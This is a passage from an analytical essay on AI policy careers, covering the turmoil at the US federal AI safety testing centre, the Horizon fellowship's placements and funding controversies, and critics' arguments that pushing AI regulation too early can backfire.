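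Its leaders fared much worse. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025 after a year in the post. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, who was gone within days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, and Сизов relays a Washington Post report that officials pushed Burns out for this reason. The case is uncomfortable for people who plan to build expertise at an AI company before moving into government. The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months without a public explanation.

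By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, with "Super Intelligence" in the new name, and had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it had lost staff and stopped publishing its test reports, and that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more money and attention.

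The technical staff who stayed did what the "be in place" argument recommends: they joined early, kept their jobs through the lean period, and were there when political interest returned. Yet the centre was not central to the June dispute over Anthropic's models, and it was not among the agencies listed in a July programme to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities. It has never had regulatory powers. Being inside the government when a window opens evidently isn't enough if a different office makes the decision.

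### What happened to the fellows

Far less is public about the people who came in through fellowships. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for donors while Antony Blinken was still Secretary of State, reports that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows by then. Together with Horizon's later totals, that implies roughly 20 to 30 new fellows a year, a small number compared with the 250 AI practitioners the Biden White House reported hiring.

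The hosts that Founders Pledge names from before January 2025 are much the same as those in Horizon's later notices: federal departments, congressional offices and think tanks. But these lists combine all the years, so they can't show whether fellows moved out of the agencies when Trump took office, or how many lost a federal job. Current fellows were probably safer than most new arrivals because Horizon, rather than an agency, pays their salaries. Former fellows who had recently taken permanent agency jobs would have been on probation like other new hires.

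Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni stay in policy or government. Founders Pledge found 100% among the first fellows to finish, and every fellow it interviewed planned to stay in public service. These are good retention rates, especially through a change to an administration hostile to much of what the fellows worked on, but they don't measure influence. A former fellow counts as a success even after leaving an agency in frustration for a think tank, or spending five years writing memos that nobody reads. Most people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, so many might have stayed in the field without it.

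Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers, let alone on policy. No public study appears to measure how much fellows have influenced bills, orders or agency decisions.

Kelly made the best-documented contribution by a named person in this period, helping to write Biden's 2023 order as a White House economic adviser (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*). As director of the US AI Safety Institute, Kelly then oversaw agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). Trump revoked the order within fifteen months, but the institute outlived it, and Ball described the testing agreements as still in place in early 2025. Kelly had real influence, and some of it survived a hostile administration. But Kelly was already working for the president when the window opened, a position far from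 that of a first-year fellow.

Horizon could probably find out how much its fellows matter by comparing them with the finalists it narrowly turned down and by asking host offices which decisions would have gone differently without the fellows.

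## Can acting on urgency do harm?

So far, the worst result of hurrying into government has been wasted effort. Some critics think haste can also do lasting damage, by producing bad laws, giving opponents a reason to organise, or making officials distrust anyone who worries about AI.

### Pushing for rules too early

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, looked back on two years of advocacy after ChatGPT and concluded that campaigners had tried to achieve too much in a small policy window. The window opened before AI systems could do most of what campaigners feared, such as helping with large cyberattacks, so they had to justify strict rules by describing frightening future scenarios. They usually hedged, but people who heard the scenarios in short meetings or press coverage forgot the hedges. Leicht gives the example of AI-assisted pathogens, which left some officials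 more alarmed than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that the current danger was limited, the campaigners who had relied on this example lost credibility.

Such rules also burden companies with new paperwork immediately, while a law against a future danger doesn't visibly improve anyone's life right away. This makes it easy to build a coalition against the law. Many critics of SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, kept opposing it even after its supporters made substantial concessions, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Leicht expected the same opponents to be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and knew which attacks worked.

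Leicht would have used the window to build, fund and protect government bodies such as the AI safety institutes. These bodies had attracted experts and faced little organised opposition, and their advice would be influential when the next window opened.

Leicht concedes that the case for waiting is weaker if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, with no medium-sized accidents to serve as warnings. Leicht also concedes that campaigners should have pushed harder if they believed this was their only chance.

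A rough calculation shows how much depends on the second concession. Suppose that a hard push now has a 10% chance of producing a good law. Holding back leaves a 40% chance at the next window, while a failed push cuts that chance to 25%. If another window is certain to open in time, holding back is better, with a 40% overall chance of a good law against 32.5% for pushing. If the chance of another window is only 50%, pushing is slightly better, at about 21% against 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show why people with different AI timelines can agree about what went wrong in 2023 and still disagree about what to do next.

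Later events only partly support Leicht's argument. California passed a lighter law, SB 53, a year after the veto, so the defeat did not ruin the cause there. The warnings about hacking looked much less speculative by April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The US safety institute, which Leicht held up as a success, came close to losing most of its staff within three months of the article. Leicht had partly anticipated this, warning that the institute's link to Biden's executive order left it vulnerable.

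Another worry is that early rules will address the wrong danger. In July 2025, just after the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, Leicht's *A Moving Target* compared the problem to the fall of Singapore in the Second World War. The British had heavy guns ready for an attack from the sea to the south, but the Japanese came by land from the north.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before moving to a think tank, has pressed this point hardest. Ball told Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that "regulation invites path dependency". For example, a law might apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, when it would be better to regulate the company. Or it might hamper openly released models, which could become a useful check on a few very powerful firms. Ball admits that open models might turn out to be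 terrible, and thinks nobody knows enough yet to take big steps.

Ball's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while SB 1047 was still before the legislature, describes how a well-meant agency could go wrong. In its example, a state creates a small office to watch for catastrophic risks from AI. No catastrophe comes, and the staff want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The office already oversees the models involved, so legislators ask it to look into the complaints. It finds the developer's safety paperwork vague enough to challenge, and the legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers. One commenter on the post reasonably objected that if no such office exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will write new rules in a panic, and those may well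 be worse.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, Ball still opposed mandatory safety standards, mainly because he doubted that officials could design them well. He preferred private bodies that would check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises, much as auditors check accounts. Ball advises an AI insurance startup and holds a small stake in it. He does not always favor waiting, however. He opposed SB 1047 but later supported SB 53, having been impressed by what newer models could do.

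### The case for pushing anyway

Some people who run AI safety advocacy groups have answered these criticisms. They have an interest in doing so, since they want donors to move money from research to advocacy.

Their best argument is that a crisis does not change policy by itself. Officials have to recognise the event as the danger someone warned them about, and know what to do next. If nobody has spoken to them beforehand, they can mistake an alarming test result for a technical curiosity or a company's marketing. This is close to Kingdon's view that the work has to start before the policy window opens.

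They also argue that waiting may leave too little time. Even a popular bill could take more than two years to change what companies do, because after Congress passes it an agency has to hire staff, write detailed rules and give companies time to comply. And they doubt that delay would avoid opposition, since big technology companies employ lobbyists year-round and would notice a serious bill whenever it appeared.

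The point about preparation is convincing, but preparation isn't always enough. After the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties wanted to act and had bills ready, yet the House went home early. More meetings with officials might not have changed that. The point about opposition is weaker. Companies would have lobbied anyway, but the fight over SB 1047 also mobilised academics and smaller firms.

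None of this yet supports taking a government job. The advocates mostly want more people to persuade officials from outside, and a reader who agrees with them could just as well join a campaign group. Congressional aides and civil servants have to serve their bosses, so they can't spend their days promoting their own causes.

But the critics' arguments aren't a case against government jobs either. Leicht and Ball object to particular laws, and the institutions Leicht wants to build instead would need people willing to staff them. LawAI, a legal research organisation, assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern very powerful AI, so they cannot wait until such AI exists. Ball worked in the White House, where his projects included strengthening the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop people from making dangerous viruses. If officials are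 likely to write bad rules, that is also a reason to want more people in government who understand the technology. The danger comes mainly from newcomers who feel they must get a law passed while in office.

### Who pays the fellows?

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and closely aligned with effective altruism. The fellows came through Horizon. All three senators leading Schumer's work on AI had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

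Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Stretton argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, which would rule out much of the AI work. Other critics feared that the network would draw attention from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

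Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies.

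Zwetsloot's denial about screening is harder to accept without qualification. Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, inviting candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the denial may be literally true. But a programme can attract like-minded people without testing anyone's beliefs, especially if many applicants hear of it through the same career advisers.

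Those advisers share a funder with the fellowship. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows. It has also been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which recommends the fellowship, and it paid for almost all of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that has hosted fellows. A newcomer could therefore get career advice, a salary and a placement from organisations that all relied on the same donor. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but 80,000 Hours and Horizon are not independent sources when they agree that government needs more AI experts.

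By 2025 the criticism was also coming from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on fellows who had worked on limiting the export of AI chips to China. It also reported that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and his wife, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. But the Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which does not suggest a partisan operation. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

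Such details may not protect anyone once a movement has become a political target. In September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". A hostile official could now see someone who took a fellowship in 2023 because an office needed technical help as a political opponent. Such associations can end a government job within days, as reportedly happened to Collin Burns at the federal testing centre.

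Advocates didn't create the whole partisan divide over AI, though. In *Making AI policy* (Grossmann 2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state AI bills. The study ended in 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, and found that states where Democrats controlled the whole government were already more likely to adopt AI laws. The difference was in consumer protection; bills on other subjects, such as attracting investment, showed no clear party pattern.

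Horizon's strongest defence is that short-staffed offices would depend more on company lobbyists without its fellows. The law has allowed nonprofits to pay for such placements since 1970, and other organisations, including TechCongress, fund similar fellows. Zwetsloot has said he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. Irwin reports that other House members are expected to follow Moran in recruiting their own AI staff. That would do more to settle who these people work for than further denials from Horizon would.

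Until that happens, the urgency argument makes the legitimacy problem worse. A privately funded placement is one of the quickest ways into government for people without political experience, so those in the greatest hurry are likely to take the jobs most open to this criticism.

### What can go wrong on the job

In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours warns that government work often involves long hours, low job security and high turnover, and that burnout is unusually common. Staff may have to keep rebuilding relationships as colleagues and bosses leave. Choosing a party can also rule out some jobs for years. These drawbacks are easier to accept for someone who expects a long career in government than for someone who gave up a good job elsewhere to take advantage of one policy window.

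80,000 Hours also warns that government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other ways of working on AI governance. A harmful government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report is to correct. A well-meaning official might tie AI safety to one political camp, hold back technology that would have done a lot of good, or give the false impression that someone has the risks under control. That last mistake is a real possibility at the federal testing centre, where capable staff lend credibility to an office that has stopped publishing its results.

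To reduce these risks, 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that could have a large negative effect, get training and build a network, and take on only as much influence as their abilities justify. The advice is sensible, but most of it takes time to follow. Horizon's ten weeks of training can teach someone how a bill moves through Congress, but probably not how to judge whether an AI bill is good.

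One good reply to this concern is that junior staff rarely make policy alone. When Politico asked about the Horizon fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior aides. Another is that if a careful person turns down a job for fear of doing harm, the office will probably hire someone else, who may know less or worry less. 80,000 Hours still thinks working in government may be the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact.

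But supervision works only if the supervisor can spot mistakes. A newcomer who knows about AI is most useful in an office where nobody else does, and nobody there is likely to notice when the newcomer makes a mistake about AI.
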